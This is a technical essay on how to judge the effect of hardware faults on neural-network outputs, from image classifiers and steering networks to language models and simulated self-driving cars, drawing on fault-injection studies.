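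Stored data are harder to judge because an error that is harmless now may do harm later. A language model reads its own earlier tokens and a store of intermediate results, and Huang and colleagues describe how an error in either can alter the text that follows. When thousands of requests from different users begin with the same instructions, a server can process those instructions once and reuse the stored results. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, flipped single bits in such a store for the language model Qwen3-8B. On a set of multiple-choice questions, a flip turned 3.8% of the correct answers into wrong ones.

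The corrupted data stay in memory and can affect later answers, though someone who looked only at the first answer after the flip would probably have called the fault harmless. The expected number of wrong answers is *h* × *N*, where *h* is the share of answers harmed and *N* is the number of requests. At 3.8%, that is 38 wrong answers per 1,000 requests that the model would otherwise have answered correctly. Yamamoto and Matsuura cite records from one provider in which shared instructions remained in use for up to 1,200 minutes. To apply the predicate here, an engineer would have to include every later use in the task, and nobody can list them all in advance, so an exact check is the better choice for stored data. In earlier work by the same researchers, a checksum on the stored block caught all 120 injected flips with negligible overhead.

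Sometimes a task succeeds only because of a backup. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports 2,400 faults injected into the graphics processor of a simulated self-driving car. About 1.9% of them corrupted the commands for steering, braking or acceleration, but none led to a safety breach. The paper attributes this to sensor fusion, which combines several sensors and can compensate for errors in one of them. The camera network's output may therefore have been usable in this car but not in one with only a camera. A second sensor does not always make up for a bad first one, though. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), faults in the camera or the laser scanner caused safety violations in Apollo, a driving system that combines both. These faults were in the sensors rather than in the computing chip. An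 engineer who relies on a backup should treat it as part of the situation *s* and also report what happens without it.

Luck is a different matter, because nobody designed it and it may not recur. Suppose a fault deletes a pedestrian from the detector's output, and the pedestrian happens to turn back before reaching the road. The drive ends well, so the predicate equals 1 for that situation. A better measure averages over the situations in which the same output could have occurred:

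*V*(*ŷ*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × U(*ŷ*, *u*, *t*, *s*),

where *p*(*s*) is the probability of situation *s*. The engineer can then count a failure when *V* falls below a required level, whatever happened in the one run observed.

Estimating this average takes many runs. In the driving experiment, 1.9% of the 2,400 faults corrupted a command, or about 46 cases. If the faults are independent, seeing no breach in 46 cases is still compatible with a breach rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. Yamamoto and Matsuura had the same problem when they looked for questions that their model sometimes gets wrong. They sampled 16 answers to each question, but a model that is right 95% of the time on a question has a 44% chance of getting all 16 right.

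### The argument for counting only unusable outputs

The case for usability-based measures rests on four premises:

1. An output matters only through its use.
2. Many corruptions leave the use unharmed.
3. Treating those corruptions as failures wastes time, energy or protection.
4. It is possible to tell usable outputs from unusable ones well enough.

If all four premises hold, engineers should count a corrupted output as a failure only when it is unusable. Some premises are stronger than others, and the third and fourth depend heavily on how engineers plan to use the count.

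### Uses that nobody listed

The first premise seems hard to deny, since an error does no harm if nobody acts on it. But a changed output is also evidence about the hardware. One wrong pixel may come from a passing particle, or from a wire that has just become stuck and will damage every later image. A system that ignores the pixel because the image is usable misses an early warning. Similarly, Li and Yeung acknowledge that programmers may need the exact contents of registers and memory when debugging, and that an error that is harmless to one program may spread to another and crash it.

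These are further uses of the output. A maintenance engineer looking for failing chips also uses it, and for that task even a harmless mismatch is valuable information. A system can pass the image on and also record the mismatch. The premise still holds, but only if "use" covers more than what the next program does with the output.

In the proton test, the chip went wrong once and then gave 39 wrong answers. Events and wrong answers should be recorded separately, because someone estimating how often radiation upsets the chip needs to count one event, while someone relying on the answers needs to count 39 failures.

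### How many corruptions are harmless

The evidence for the second premise varies enormously from one application to another. Yamamoto and Matsuura's experiment shows this most clearly, because they used the same model and the same kind of bit flip for several tasks. For every 1,000 answers that were right without the flip, they found:

| Task | Changed by the flip | Changed but still right | Changed and wrong |
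|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 130 | about 127 | 2.9 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 640 | about 602 | 38 |
| Trivia questions | 5.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

The model gives about as many wrong answers when it writes code as when it answers trivia questions, but an exact comparison makes it look about 25 times as vulnerable on code. The number of wrong answers for code comes from only four programming problems and could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 8, but even 8 would be a small part of the 130 changes.

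Yamamoto and Matsuura explain the pattern by how reliable the model is on each question. When it reliably answers correctly, it tends to give the same answer even if the wording changes. Questions that the model sometimes gets wrong without any fault made up 11% of the trivia cases and accounted for all the harm. Changes in wording tend to occur where two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, which often has nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

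Such variation is the main objection to the premise, which is false for some programs. Li and Yeung point out that sorting a list has only one correct result, so little or no corruption can be tolerated. Tolerance can differ even between two parts of one device. Breuer and colleagues found that, in some designs of a video encoder's motion-estimation circuit, more than 99.2% of single stuck-at faults had almost no effect on picture quality. In one design of another part of the encoder, only 50% of such faults were acceptable, although the criterion was different.

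For the argument to work, the premise has to hold only in the application being evaluated, where an engineer can test it. But a high share of harmless corruptions in one application is no reason to expect a high share in another.

### What the false alarms cost

If a system with duplication repeats the work after every mismatch, many of the repeats will be unnecessary, but hardware faults are so rare that the repeats take very little time. The four steps of the building program take 77 milliseconds in total, so if a fault changed one output a day, repeating all four each time would take less than a millionth of the running time. In *Selective Hardening*, Bolchini and colleagues also call the overhead of correcting errors negligible because faults are rare.

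There is a strong objection to using usability only to avoid repeats. The 2019 system for satellite photos still runs every step twice, so most of the extra work of duplication remains. It saves about 6% of the time on average in runs where a fault occurs, and none in other runs. More frequent faults would increase the time spent on repeats, but they would have to occur far more often than once a day for avoiding repeats to save much time.

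The premise is much stronger when protection slows every run or when a defect is permanent. Duplicating a layer takes extra time on every input, whether or not a fault occurs. If faults in that layer almost never make the output unusable, the designer can leave it unprotected and save that time. Rerunning a computation may not correct an error caused by a permanent defect such as a stuck bit, so a manufacturer that insists on exact outputs has to discard the chip. Breuer's original argument was about such chips, so the rarity of soft errors does not weaken it.

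### Telling usable from unusable

The fourth premise is the most open to challenge, because oracles make mistakes in both directions. An oracle may accept an output that is unusable. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) examines language models trained on graphics processors with permanent faults. Between 57% and 76% of the training runs ended with the same perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) as the fault-free run. In other runs, the training curve jumped and recovered, or drifted slowly. On actual tasks, even the faulty models that seemed to have recovered did worse than the fault-free ones. An engineer who took a recovered curve as the sign of a usable model would have accepted them.

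The opposite mistake is to reject a usable answer. Yamamoto and Matsuura's scoring program compared trivia answers with a list of accepted spellings, and marked "Tamar River" as wrong because the list had "Tamar". The program counted 59% of the changed trivia answers as harmful. When the researchers read the answers themselves, they counted 47%, so about a fifth of the apparent harm came from the scoring.

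Judging outputs during operation is harder still, because there are no known correct answers to compare them with. Most of the harmed answers in the same experiment looked like the model's ordinary mistakes. On the multiple-choice questions, 303 of 659 harmed answers lacked the required closing tag, which a simple program could detect, but on the other tasks every harmed answer had the correct format. Yamamoto and Matsuura conclude that a system should check the stored data rather than the answers.

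Defenders of usability can reply that exact comparison is also an oracle, and often a poor one. It labels every changed output as unusable. For the model's code, that label was wrong about 98% of the time. The choice is therefore between oracles with different errors, and it depends on what those errors cost. Let *p* be the probability that a corrupted output is unusable, *H* the cost of accepting an unusable output and *R* the cost of repeating the computation. Keeping the output is worthwhile if

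*p* × *H* < *R*, or *p* < *R*/*H*.

If accepting an unusable satellite photo is ten times as bad as processing it again, the system should keep any photo with less than a 10% chance of being unusable. If accepting an unusable output is a million times as bad as repeating the computation, the chance must be below one in a million. Few oracles could establish a chance that low, so the system should repeat the computation after every mismatch.

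Biasielli and colleagues accept some misclassification on these grounds. In their journal paper, they describe the difference between usable and unusable outputs as "often context-related" and restrict the method to tasks that are not critical to safety or to the mission. They also suggest replacing the oracle with the end user's own application where it is available. This removes the errors that come from imitating the user, although a single run of the real application may still succeed because of a backup or luck.

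## What counts as usable, task by task

Running the end user's own application after every injected fault is rarely practical, so most usability oracles apply a short rule to the output instead. The rule depends on the type of output, such as a label, a steering angle, a set of bounding boxes, a labelled image or text. The less closely the rule matches what the user does with the output, the less reliably the usability rate indicates whether the task would succeed.

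### Classification: the same label or the same action

In *Selective Hardening*, Bolchini and colleagues tested two image classifiers, one that sorts pictures into ten everyday classes and one that reads traffic signs. They counted a corrupted output as usable if its class matched the fault-free network's prediction. This criterion is equivalent to SDC-1, which checks whether the top label has changed, so judging classifiers by usability instead of correctness gives the same results.

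Like SDC-1, the rule ignores how serious a mistake is. Reading a 70 km/h limit as 80 counts as much as reading a stop sign as a speed limit.

A confidence margin is stricter. One such rule counts a fault as safe only if the top score moves by less than 5%. Fault A, which lowers "truck" from 0.70 to 0.55, leaves a usable label but is unsafe by this margin. The margin makes sense if the downstream program uses the score, for example to weigh the camera against a radar. But 5% has no better basis than the 10% and 20% used for the confidence classes, because the right number depends on that program. Software that brakes for trucks scoring above 0.60 will still brake after a drop from 0.95 to 0.65 (32%), but not after a drop from 0.61 to 0.59 (3%).

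In 2022, Laskar, Rahman and colleagues came closer to the task in *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures between Algorithmic Inaccuracy and Transient Hardware Faults* by considering what a self-driving car would do with the wrong label. They sorted ImageNet's 1,000 labels into ten groups. Six groups form a critical set: people, four-wheelers, two-wheelers, emergency vehicles, big animals, and buildings and landscape. The other four form a harmless set: small animals, household objects and tools, birds and aircraft, and boats. A label change is safety-critical if the fault-free label is in the critical set and the new label is in any other group. Mistaking a bus for an albatross is therefore safety-critical, but mistaking it for a cab is not, because the car would brake for either vehicle.

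When thousands of single-bit faults were injected into 25 networks, 1% to 4% of the faults changed the label on ImageNet, and on average 26% of those changes were safety-critical. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, 1% to 2% changed the label, and 37% of those changes were safety-critical. If only safety-critical changes count as failures, label matching overstates the number of failures by a factor of about three or four.

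Laskar and colleagues also applied the grouping to the mistakes that networks make without any fault. These mistakes tend to confuse similar classes, such as mistaking a baby for a boy, and on ImageNet fewer than 10% of them were safety-critical. A mistake caused by a fault was 4.1 times as likely to be safety-critical on ImageNet, and 2.3 times as likely on CIFAR-100. The researchers conclude that networks in safety-critical systems probably need protection from hardware faults, even though they also make mistakes without faults.

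The comparison shows that mistakes caused by faults are more often safety-critical than the network's own mistakes, but not that faults cause more safety-critical mistakes in total. An ImageNet network mislabels about 25% of images without any fault. If 7% of those mistakes are safety-critical, they affect about 1.8% of all images. If a fault occurred during every image, 2% of the faults changed the label, and 26% of those changes were safety-critical, they would affect only another 0.5% of images. Real faults are far rarer than one per image.

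The 26% also depends on the test pictures. About 30% of them came from the critical set, which contains about a quarter of the labels. If a fault replaced the label with one drawn at random, a picture from the critical set would keep a label from its own group at most a quarter of the time. Between 22% and 30% of all label changes would then be safety-critical. The measured average falls in this range, so the labels that faults produce may be almost random. Pictures from a car's camera mostly show vehicles, people and buildings, and on such pictures the same faults would make a much higher share of label changes safety-critical.

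Whoever draws up the groups also influences the result. Rahman, Laskar and Li, in *Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults on deep learning neural network inference* (2024), repeated the ImageNet analysis with two other groupings. One merged all road vehicles into a single group. The other split the big animals into four groups, divided some of the harmless groups, and moved weapons into the critical set. The table gives the share of mistakes that were safety-critical, as a range over the networks:

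| Grouping | Mistakes without a fault | Label changes caused by faults |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6–8% | 10–37% |
| Road vehicles merged | 5–7% | 5–40% |
| More, smaller groups | 8–10% | 21–40% |

The second column covers images that the networks classified correctly before the fault. Rahman and colleagues conclude that faults do more harm than ordinary mistakes under every grouping. This is true of the averages but perhaps not of every network, since the lowest figure with merged vehicles is 5%, no higher than the rate for ordinary mistakes. The lowest figure also quadruples between the second and third groupings, even though the faults and labels are the same.

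Under all three groupings, mistaking a flower for a boy never counts as safety-critical, because Laskar and colleagues expect the car only to be overcautious. This part of the rule is open to challenge, since a car that brakes hard on a motorway for a child who isn't there may be hit from behind.

### Steering: what justifies five degrees

Bolchini and colleagues also tested two networks that steer a car from camera images, Comma.ai's steering model and PilotNet. They called an output usable if it differed from the expected angle by less than 5°, a limit taken from an earlier analysis with the fault-injection tool TensorFI. The rule does not account for the car's speed, the width of the lane or how long the error lasts, all of which affect whether 5° is harmless.

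Simple geometry shows how much. A car with wheelbase *L* whose front wheels are off by an angle *δ* drifts sideways by roughly

drift = (*v* × *t*)² × tan *δ* / (2*L*),

where *v* is its speed and *t* is how long the error lasts. Assume that the 5° refers to the steering wheel, that the front wheels turn by one fifteenth of that, and that the wheelbase is 2.7 metres:

| Speed | Duration of the error | Drift |
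|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | one video frame (1/30 s) | 1 mm |
| 30 m/s | 1 s | 1 m |
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 1 s | 3 cm |

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. At motorway speed, an error just under 5° that lasts a second takes the car out of the lane, yet each output during that second counts as usable under the rule. A 40° error in a single frame moves the car by about 9 millimetres but counts as unusable. The rule is therefore too strict for many transient faults and too lenient for a permanent fault on a fast road.

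An engineer could instead calculate the steering limit from how far the road allows the car to drift. If the car may drift by 30 centimetres in the second before a correction arrives, the limit is about 1.5° of steering wheel at 30 m/s and 14° at 10 m/s. This calculation still ignores the tyres, the time the wheel takes to turn, and the network's ability to correct the error once the next camera image shows the car's new position. Accounting for these requires a test in which the car moves.

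The choice of reference matters for steering angles, as it does for labels. Suppose the expected angle is the fault-free network's prediction, and that network already steers 4° too far to the left. If a fault moves the angle another 4° to the left, the output counts as usable even though it is 8° from the correct angle. A fault that moves the angle 6° to the right makes the output unusable, although it is only 2° from the correct angle.

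### Object detection: which boxes match

A detector may draw dozens of boxes, so a rule must first decide which boxes in the faulty output correspond to boxes in the fault-free one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover. Two boxes match if their IoU exceeds a threshold and they have the same label. Two further scores then describe the whole output:

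precision = matched boxes ÷ boxes in the faulty output,

recall = matched boxes ÷ boxes in the fault-free output.

Precision falls when a detector reports a nonexistent object, and recall falls when it misses a real one. Suppose the fault-free detector finds nine parked cars and one pedestrian. If a fault deletes either the pedestrian or one of the cars, precision is 100% and recall is 90%. A rule that requires at least 90% recall accepts both outputs, though detecting the pedestrian matters far more for planning than detecting the ninth car.

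The overlap threshold raises a separate problem. For buildings in aerial images, researchers have used a threshold of 85%. If two square boxes have sides of length *s* and one is shifted sideways by *d*, their IoU is

IoU = (*s* − *d*) / (*s* + *d*).

If a square box shifts along one of its sides, its intersection over union with the original box stays above 85% as long as the shift is less than about 8% of the side length. A house 10 metres wide may therefore shift by 0.8 metres, and a warehouse 100 metres wide by 8 metres. Someone counting buildings can accept both shifts and much larger ones, but someone planning a trench beside the warehouse cannot accept 8 metres. The permitted shift grows with the size of the object, while the tolerance of a digger or a robot's gripper is a fixed distance.

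IoU also doesn't distinguish boxes that are too large from boxes that are too small. A box whose area is 15% too small and a box whose area is 18% too large both score 0.85 against the original. When a car passes a cyclist, the large box makes the car leave more room than necessary, while the small one may exclude part of the cyclist. An engineer who knows the downstream planner could set separate limits for the two errors, but not with a single IoU threshold.

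### Segmentation: no shared meaning of "critical"

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, so that its output, called a mask, might show the road in one colour and people in another. A fault can change one pixel or all of them. Turco, Fezza and colleagues (2025), in *APSS Metrics for Fault Detection*, point out that researchers have no shared definition of a critical fault in segmentation, which makes their protection methods hard to compare. They describe three competing rules, each of which compares the faulty mask with the fault-free one:

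- Average precision: the fault is critical if AP50, a score that accepts an object as found when at least half of it overlaps, falls below 0.5.
- Mean IoU: the IoU of each class, averaged over the classes. A drop of up to 5% is acceptable, a drop of 5% to 10% is a warning, and anything larger is critical.
- Pixel accuracy: the fault is critical if at least 1% of the pixels change, or if any class appears or vanishes.

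The rules can contradict one another on simple cases. Take a street scene of two million pixels with 19 classes, in which a pedestrian covers 5,000 pixels and trees and sky cover a fifth of the picture each. Using the fault-free mask as the reference, the second and third rules give:

| Effect of the fault | Mean IoU | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One of two pedestrians vanishes | acceptable (drop of 2.6%) | tolerable (0.25% of pixels) |
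| The only pedestrian vanishes | warning (drop of 5.3%) | critical (a class vanishes) |
| The edge between trees and sky shifts by 1.5% of all pixels | acceptable (drop of 0.8%) | critical |

A driver would worry about the first two cases but not the third. Pixel accuracy is wrong on two of them. Mean IoU ranks the cases sensibly, but a fault that erases a pedestrian from the output still passes as long as another pedestrian remains in view.

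To have something to test such rules against, Turco and colleagues built the Faulty Output Dataset. They took Fast-SCNN, a segmentation network that they had trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from cities. They flipped the most significant bit in randomly chosen weights, which gave 8,439 permanent faults, and applied these to 500 images. From the results they selected 68,001 masks and labelled each by hand as critical or tolerable. A mask is critical if it meets at least one of three conditions:

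1. Every pixel has the same class.
2. A large connected region is wrong, so that an object loses its recognisable shape.
3. A connected region is wrong in a class that implies a human presence, from pedestrians and riders to cars and bicycles.

The third condition accounts for what matters to a driver, which an average over pixels does not. The conditions still leave room for judgement because "large" isn't defined by a number. They also don't account for where an object is, so a wrong patch on a parked car across the square counts as much as one on a cyclist just ahead. A poster by Turco, in *Enhancing AI Systems Safety and Reliability* (2026), describes the labels as nearly free of annotation error. That means people applied the conditions accurately, but a car might still need different conditions.

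Turco and colleagues then proposed four measures that need no fault-free mask, which a working car doesn't have. They compute each from the faulty mask alone:

- Area is the number of pixels in a class.
- Position gives every pixel a weight that grows steadily across the image, and adds up the weights of the pixels in the class. If a patch of road moves from the bottom of the picture to the top, its area stays the same but this sum changes.
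- Symmetry folds the mask in half, keeps the pixels where the class lies on top of itself, and adds up their weights.
- Shape counts right angles. It traces the borders between classes, keeps horizontal and vertical runs of at least three pixels, and counts the points where they cross.

They ran the fault-free network on the Cityscapes training images and recorded the normal range of every measure. The first three measures have a range for each class, and the number of right angles has one range for the whole mask, from 13 to 1,220. If any measure falls outside its range, the mask counts as critical. For example, a mask that is all road is critical because it has about 2.1 million road pixels, which is above the upper limit of 1.2 million.

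On the hand-labelled dataset, the combined measures did almost as well as the rules that use the fault-free mask:

| Rule | Critical masks flagged | Tolerable masks flagged | Needs the fault-free mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four measures combined | 99.05% | 1.83% | no |
| Mean IoU | 99.40% | 0.19% | yes |
| Pixel accuracy | 99.97% | 11.08% | yes |

The 11% for pixel accuracy probably comes from changes like the shifted treetops. The symmetry measure found 97.74% of the critical masks by itself, while the shape measure found only 56.76%.

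These results are more informative about severe faults than subtle ones. Turco and colleagues flipped the most significant bit to get as many critical faults as possible, and 88% of the masks are critical. In 43% of the dataset, or about half of all critical masks, the mask assigns the whole image to a single class. The area measure catches all of these, because no class has an upper limit as large as the image.

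The limits are much weaker against a missing pedestrian. Only road has a lower area limit above zero. A normal street scene may contain no people, so zero is within the normal range for the area, position and symmetry of "person". If a fault erases everyone in the picture, all three become zero, and the mask passes unless the number of right angles or a measure of another class falls outside its range. In video, a limit on the change between frames could catch the disappearance, because a person visible in one frame is rarely gone by the next.

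### Text: changed words and right answers

Two correct answers to the same question may share almost no sentences, so comparison with a fault-free run is less informative for text than for any other output. Researchers judge text by at least four kinds of rule: comparing the tokens, comparing the final answer, running the generated program, and scoring the text's similarity to a reference.

Since a language model reads its own earlier tokens, a fault that changes one token also changes the input for every later step. Suppose a model has to work out how many pencils remain if someone has three boxes of twelve and gives away six. Without a fault, it writes "There are 3 × 12 = 36 pencils. 36 − 6 = 30." Three hypothetical faults might lead to these texts:

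| Text after the fault | Exact match | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| "First multiply 3 by 12 to get 36. Taking away 6 leaves 30." | failure | right |
| "There are 3 × 12 = 26 pencils. 26 − 6 = 20." | failure | wrong |
| "There are 3 × 12 = 26 pencils. 36 − 6 = 30." | failure | right |

In the first text, the fault changed the opening word, and almost every token after it is different, but the model still had the question in its context and reached the same result another way. In the second, the fault changed a number that the later steps used. The third differs from the original by a single wrong number, but the model recovered and gave the right answer, so the text is usable for someone who only needs the answer but not for a pupil who is learning to multiply.

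Huang and colleagues found this difference between tokens when they injected faults while a model solved one problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. They injected 100 faults at every fourth step between the 4th and 64th. At most steps, the model still gave the right answer in nearly every run. At two steps, accuracy fell by up to 10%, a drop that an average over all steps would hide. They suggest that the tokens that matter most are those the reasoning depends on, such as numbers used in a calculation, rather than words like "the".

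A model that writes out its reasoning has more chances to make mistakes, but it can also correct them. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, ran more than 13 million fault injections and found that step-by-step reasoning made models more reliable on reasoning tasks because they could recover from corrupted tokens. An exact comparison with the fault-free output would count every such recovery as a failure.

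The gap between exact match and answer accuracy is widest on multiple-choice questions. Huang and colleagues had their models answer in a fixed format, so that the first generated token determined whether the answer was right. On a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy fell from 83.71% to 79.47% when a fault struck the computation of that token. Faults in later steps may have changed the rest of the text a great deal, but they did not change accuracy because the scoring depended only on the first token.

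Sun and colleagues had their models score each option in a multiple-choice question instead of writing text, so a fault mattered only if it changed which option came first. They found that text-writing tasks were more vulnerable, because errors spread from token to token. A good multiple-choice result under faults is therefore weak evidence about a chatbot, whose users read the whole reply. Huang and colleagues saw DeepSeek sometimes switch from English to Chinese after a fault. A scoring program that checks only for the correct letter could accept such a reply even if the user could not read it.

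For code, researchers can come much closer to the real task because they can run the program. Huang and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests. Without faults, the models' programs passed 42.43% of the time on average, and a fault in the computation of the first token reduced this to 38.48%. A program with new variable names or a different kind of loop can still pass the tests, though it would fail an exact comparison. This is why Yamamoto and Matsuura found so many changed programs that were still right. Tests can also miss errors. If a fault changes "less than or equal to" into "less than", the program fails only when a test includes the case where the two values are equal.

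The pass rate can make later faults look less harmful than they are. When Huang and colleagues injected a computation fault at a random later step, 41.99% of the programs still passed. This is partly because some faults arrived after the solution was complete, as the models could generate up to 512 tokens per problem and many solutions are much shorter.

How long a fault persists also matters. A computation fault affects one pass through the network, so the rest of the text is unaffected if the model still outputs the right token and the stored context is intact. A flipped bit in a weight affects every later pass. When faults struck while the model was processing the problem, HumanEval accuracy was 40.18% with computation faults and 38.23% with weight faults.

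Besides counting changed texts, Chai and colleagues measured how often their six models completed a task correctly with up to eight faults per run. On GSM8K, some models still succeeded in about 60% of runs with eight faults. On WikiText-2, which measures how well a model predicts a passage of text, GPT-2's share of correct runs fell from 68.6% to less than 10%. Chai and colleagues conclude that language modelling and long summaries are more vulnerable than reasoning.

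Part of that difference may come from the scoring. A mathematics answer stays correct however much the underlying probabilities shift, as long as the model gives the same final number. The WikiText-2 score is perplexity, which depends on the probability of every token in the passage, so even a small disturbance changes it. Judging whether a run is still correct therefore requires a threshold for how much perplexity may change, like the 5° threshold for steering.

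The choice of test cases also limits the comparison. Chai and colleagues used either single questions that each model reliably answered correctly without faults, or a single passage. GPT-2 solves only 1.14% of the GSM8K problems, so the problem it reliably solved was hardly typical of the set.

Translations and summaries have neither a single right answer nor a test to run. Sun and colleagues scored them by similarity to a reference written in advance. ROUGE-1, for example, measures how many words a summary shares with the reference. If the reference is "The bridge is not safe" and a fault turns "not" into "now", four of the five words still match, so the summary scores 80% despite meaning the opposite. "Engineers have found dangerous cracks" would properly warn the reader but score zero, because it shares no words with the reference.

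To compare tasks, Sun and colleagues divided each score with a fault by the score without one. Performance fell by 2.28% on average and by 13.09% at most. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, computation faults raised performance considerably. When Sun and colleagues examined the generated texts, they found that the quality had deteriorated significantly, despite the small average drop in scores. Like the average change in loss, the average score also doesn't show how the damage is spread. It could fall by about 2% because every summary became slightly worse, or because 2% of summaries became unreadable, and therefore unusable, while the rest were unaffected.

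## Corrupted outputs inside a running control loop

A limit such as 5° of steering applies to one output at a time. In a moving car, the network produces many outputs every second, and each one changes what the camera sees next. If a fault turns the car slightly to the left, the next image shows the road further to the right, and the network steers back. In a closed-loop test, the outputs drive a real or simulated vehicle, and the experimenters record whether it crashed, left its lane or reached its destination.

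### One steering error, two durations

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a car's movement with a standard set of equations. For the sideways position *y* and the heading *θ*, they are

d*y*/d*t* = *v* × sin *θ*,

d*θ*/d*t* = *v* × tan *δ* / *L*,

where *v* is the speed, *δ* the angle of the front wheels and *L* the wheelbase. A wrong wheel angle turns the car, and the car then moves sideways for as long as its heading is wrong, even after the wheels are straight again.

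Take the car from the earlier drift calculation (2.7-metre wheelbase, 15:1 steering ratio), now at 20 m/s (72 km/h). A 5° error at the steering wheel changes the heading by about 2.5° per second. If the network sends a command every 50 milliseconds, the error may last for one command or for twenty:

| Duration of the error | Sideways movement during the error | Heading error at its end | Sideways movement one second after it began |
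|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1 mm | 0.12° | 4 cm |
| 1 s | 43 cm | 2.5° | 43 cm |

The 5° rule treats the brief error and the lasting error alike. If nothing corrected the heading, the brief error would take about 19 seconds to carry the car 80 centimetres sideways, and in that time the network would receive hundreds of new images from which it could detect the drift. The lasting error carries the car that far in 1.4 seconds.

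The heading also matters for large, brief errors. The 40° error in a single frame moves a car at 30 m/s by only 9 millimetres while it lasts, but without a correction the car would be half a metre off course one second later, so such an error is harmless only if the rest of the loop works.

### What absorbs an error, and when it stops

The simplest protection against a wrong output is the correct one that follows it. Production driving systems compute 60 to 100 times per second, according to *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, so a correct command usually replaces a wrong one before the car has moved noticeably. This protection fails if the next output is also wrong, which can happen when the fault is in a stored weight or a stuck wire. It is also weaker when the system takes in new sensor data less often. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tests two robot policies, networks that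 turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The policies send 20 commands per second, but the robot carries out five or eight of them before the policy plans again, so one wrong plan can move the robot for 0.25 to 0.4 seconds.

Tracking filters reduce an error by combining each measurement with a prediction from earlier frames. In simplified form,

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction),

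where *K* is between 0 and 1. Suppose that *K* is 0.2 and that the car ahead stays 30 metres away. If a fault makes the detector report 40 metres in one frame, the estimate rises to 32 metres and then falls back. If the detector reports 40 metres in ten frames in a row, the estimate reaches 38.9 metres, and the filter has adopted the error. A filter also can't help with an object that has just appeared, because it has no earlier frames to compare, or with a fault that strikes after the filter.

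Many wrong outputs lead the planner to the same action as the correct output would. A planner that brakes for any obstacle within 50 metres still brakes if a fault changes an obstacle's estimated distance from 30 metres to 40, but not if the change is from 49 metres to 51. Hsiao and colleagues describe a drone that maps its surroundings as a grid of small cubes. If a fault marks an occupied cube as free, the cubes around it are still marked as occupied, so the drone avoids the obstacle anyway. Faults in the estimated time to collision, however, visibly affected the flight because they distorted the drone's estimate of how far away obstacles were.

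Other sensors and programs can compensate for a wrong output. Nvidia's driving software, DriveAV, has a separate network that detects drivable space, but the version of Baidu's Apollo tested in the same 2019 experiments had no such network. Forcing errors into the lane classification pushed Apollo outside the range of its fault-free drives in 43% of runs, while DriveAV was not vulnerable to this error. This redundancy doesn't help after the separate sources are merged, because a wrong value then goes straight to the planner.

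Finally, a car is heavy and can't change its speed or direction at once. Whether this is enough depends on the margin, which *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* defines as

margin = distance the car can travel without a collision − distance it needs to stop.

In one of its examples, a car is travelling at 33.5 m/s when another vehicle cuts in and reduces the safety margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, and the cars collide. If the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s², its stopping distance is about 112 metres, and an extra 0.3 m/s adds another 2 metres, which uses up the margin. The car would have stayed safe if its speed had increased by the same amount a few seconds earlier, when the margin was still 20 metres.

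### Random faults in a simulated car

Together, these mechanisms can absorb many faults. None of the 2,400 random faults that the 2019 researchers injected into DriveAV's graphics processor led to a safety violation, although 1.9% corrupted a command. The researchers simulated three motorway drives and ran each one 800 times, injecting one fault per run. They counted a safety violation if the car came within a metre of an object ahead or moved more than 80 centimetres from the centre of its lane. A further 7.35% of the faults crashed or hung the software, and the researchers expected backup systems to deal with those.

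They also report that 0.02% of the faults made the software misclassify an object, and that none of these errors reached the commands. The percentage can hardly refer to runs, since 0.02% of 2,400 runs is about half a run. It may be a share of frames or objects. Some misclassifications lasted up to eight frames, or about a second at the study's 7.5 frames per second.

However, the drives left a wide margin for error. In one of them, the car typically stayed at least 16 metres from the nearest object ahead. No vehicle followed it in any of the drives, so needless hard braking could not cause a rear-end collision. The result therefore covers ordinary driving with such margins, and a count of violations does not show how much of the margin a fault uses up.

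In a second series of experiments, the researchers overwrote the outputs of individual software modules in both DriveAV and Apollo instead of injecting faults into the chip. Single-frame errors at random moments never caused a violation. Corrupting randomly chosen outputs for 10 to 100 frames in a row also caused no violation, but Apollo's largest distance from the lane centre grew from 34 to 70 centimetres, close to the limit of 80.

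Holding one chosen output at an extreme value did cause violations. In one DriveAV run, the throttle was wrong for 30 consecutive frames, and the software braked until the car was back at its normal speed. But in an Apollo run with 30 wrong throttle values, the fault came when the car no longer had time to stop.

### Searching for the faults that cause hazards

If harmful faults are rare, random injection may miss all of them. The same researchers therefore built a search that looks for a dangerous fault and a dangerous moment together. It works in five steps:

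1. Simulate a drive without faults and record the software's variables in every frame.
2. Train a Bayesian network, a model of how the probable value of each variable depends on others. It covers three successive time steps and follows the order in which the driving software passes data along. The training data include drives with random faults.
3. For a given frame, set one variable to a faulty value and use the model to predict the car's speed, heading and position at the next step.
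4. Calculate the margin from that prediction. If it was positive without the fault and is zero or negative with it, list the fault as critical.
5. Run only the critical faults in the full simulator.

The researchers applied the search to three city drives with Apollo. They considered 41 types of fault, such as maximum throttle or a vanished obstacle, in each of 2,400 frames per drive. Simulating all 98,400 combinations for one drive would have taken 615 days. The search found 561 critical faults across the three drives in less than four hours, and simulating them took about 54 more hours. Of these faults, 460 (82%) caused a hazard. Most of the hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian, and 5% were lane violations.

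The 460 faults were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 frames. The search found none in the drive with no other vehicle in the car's lane. In the other two drives, the critical moments often came just after a pedestrian entered the software's model of its surroundings or the car began to brake. Missing lane markings mattered in bends with no vehicle ahead, because Apollo otherwise tends to follow the vehicle in front.

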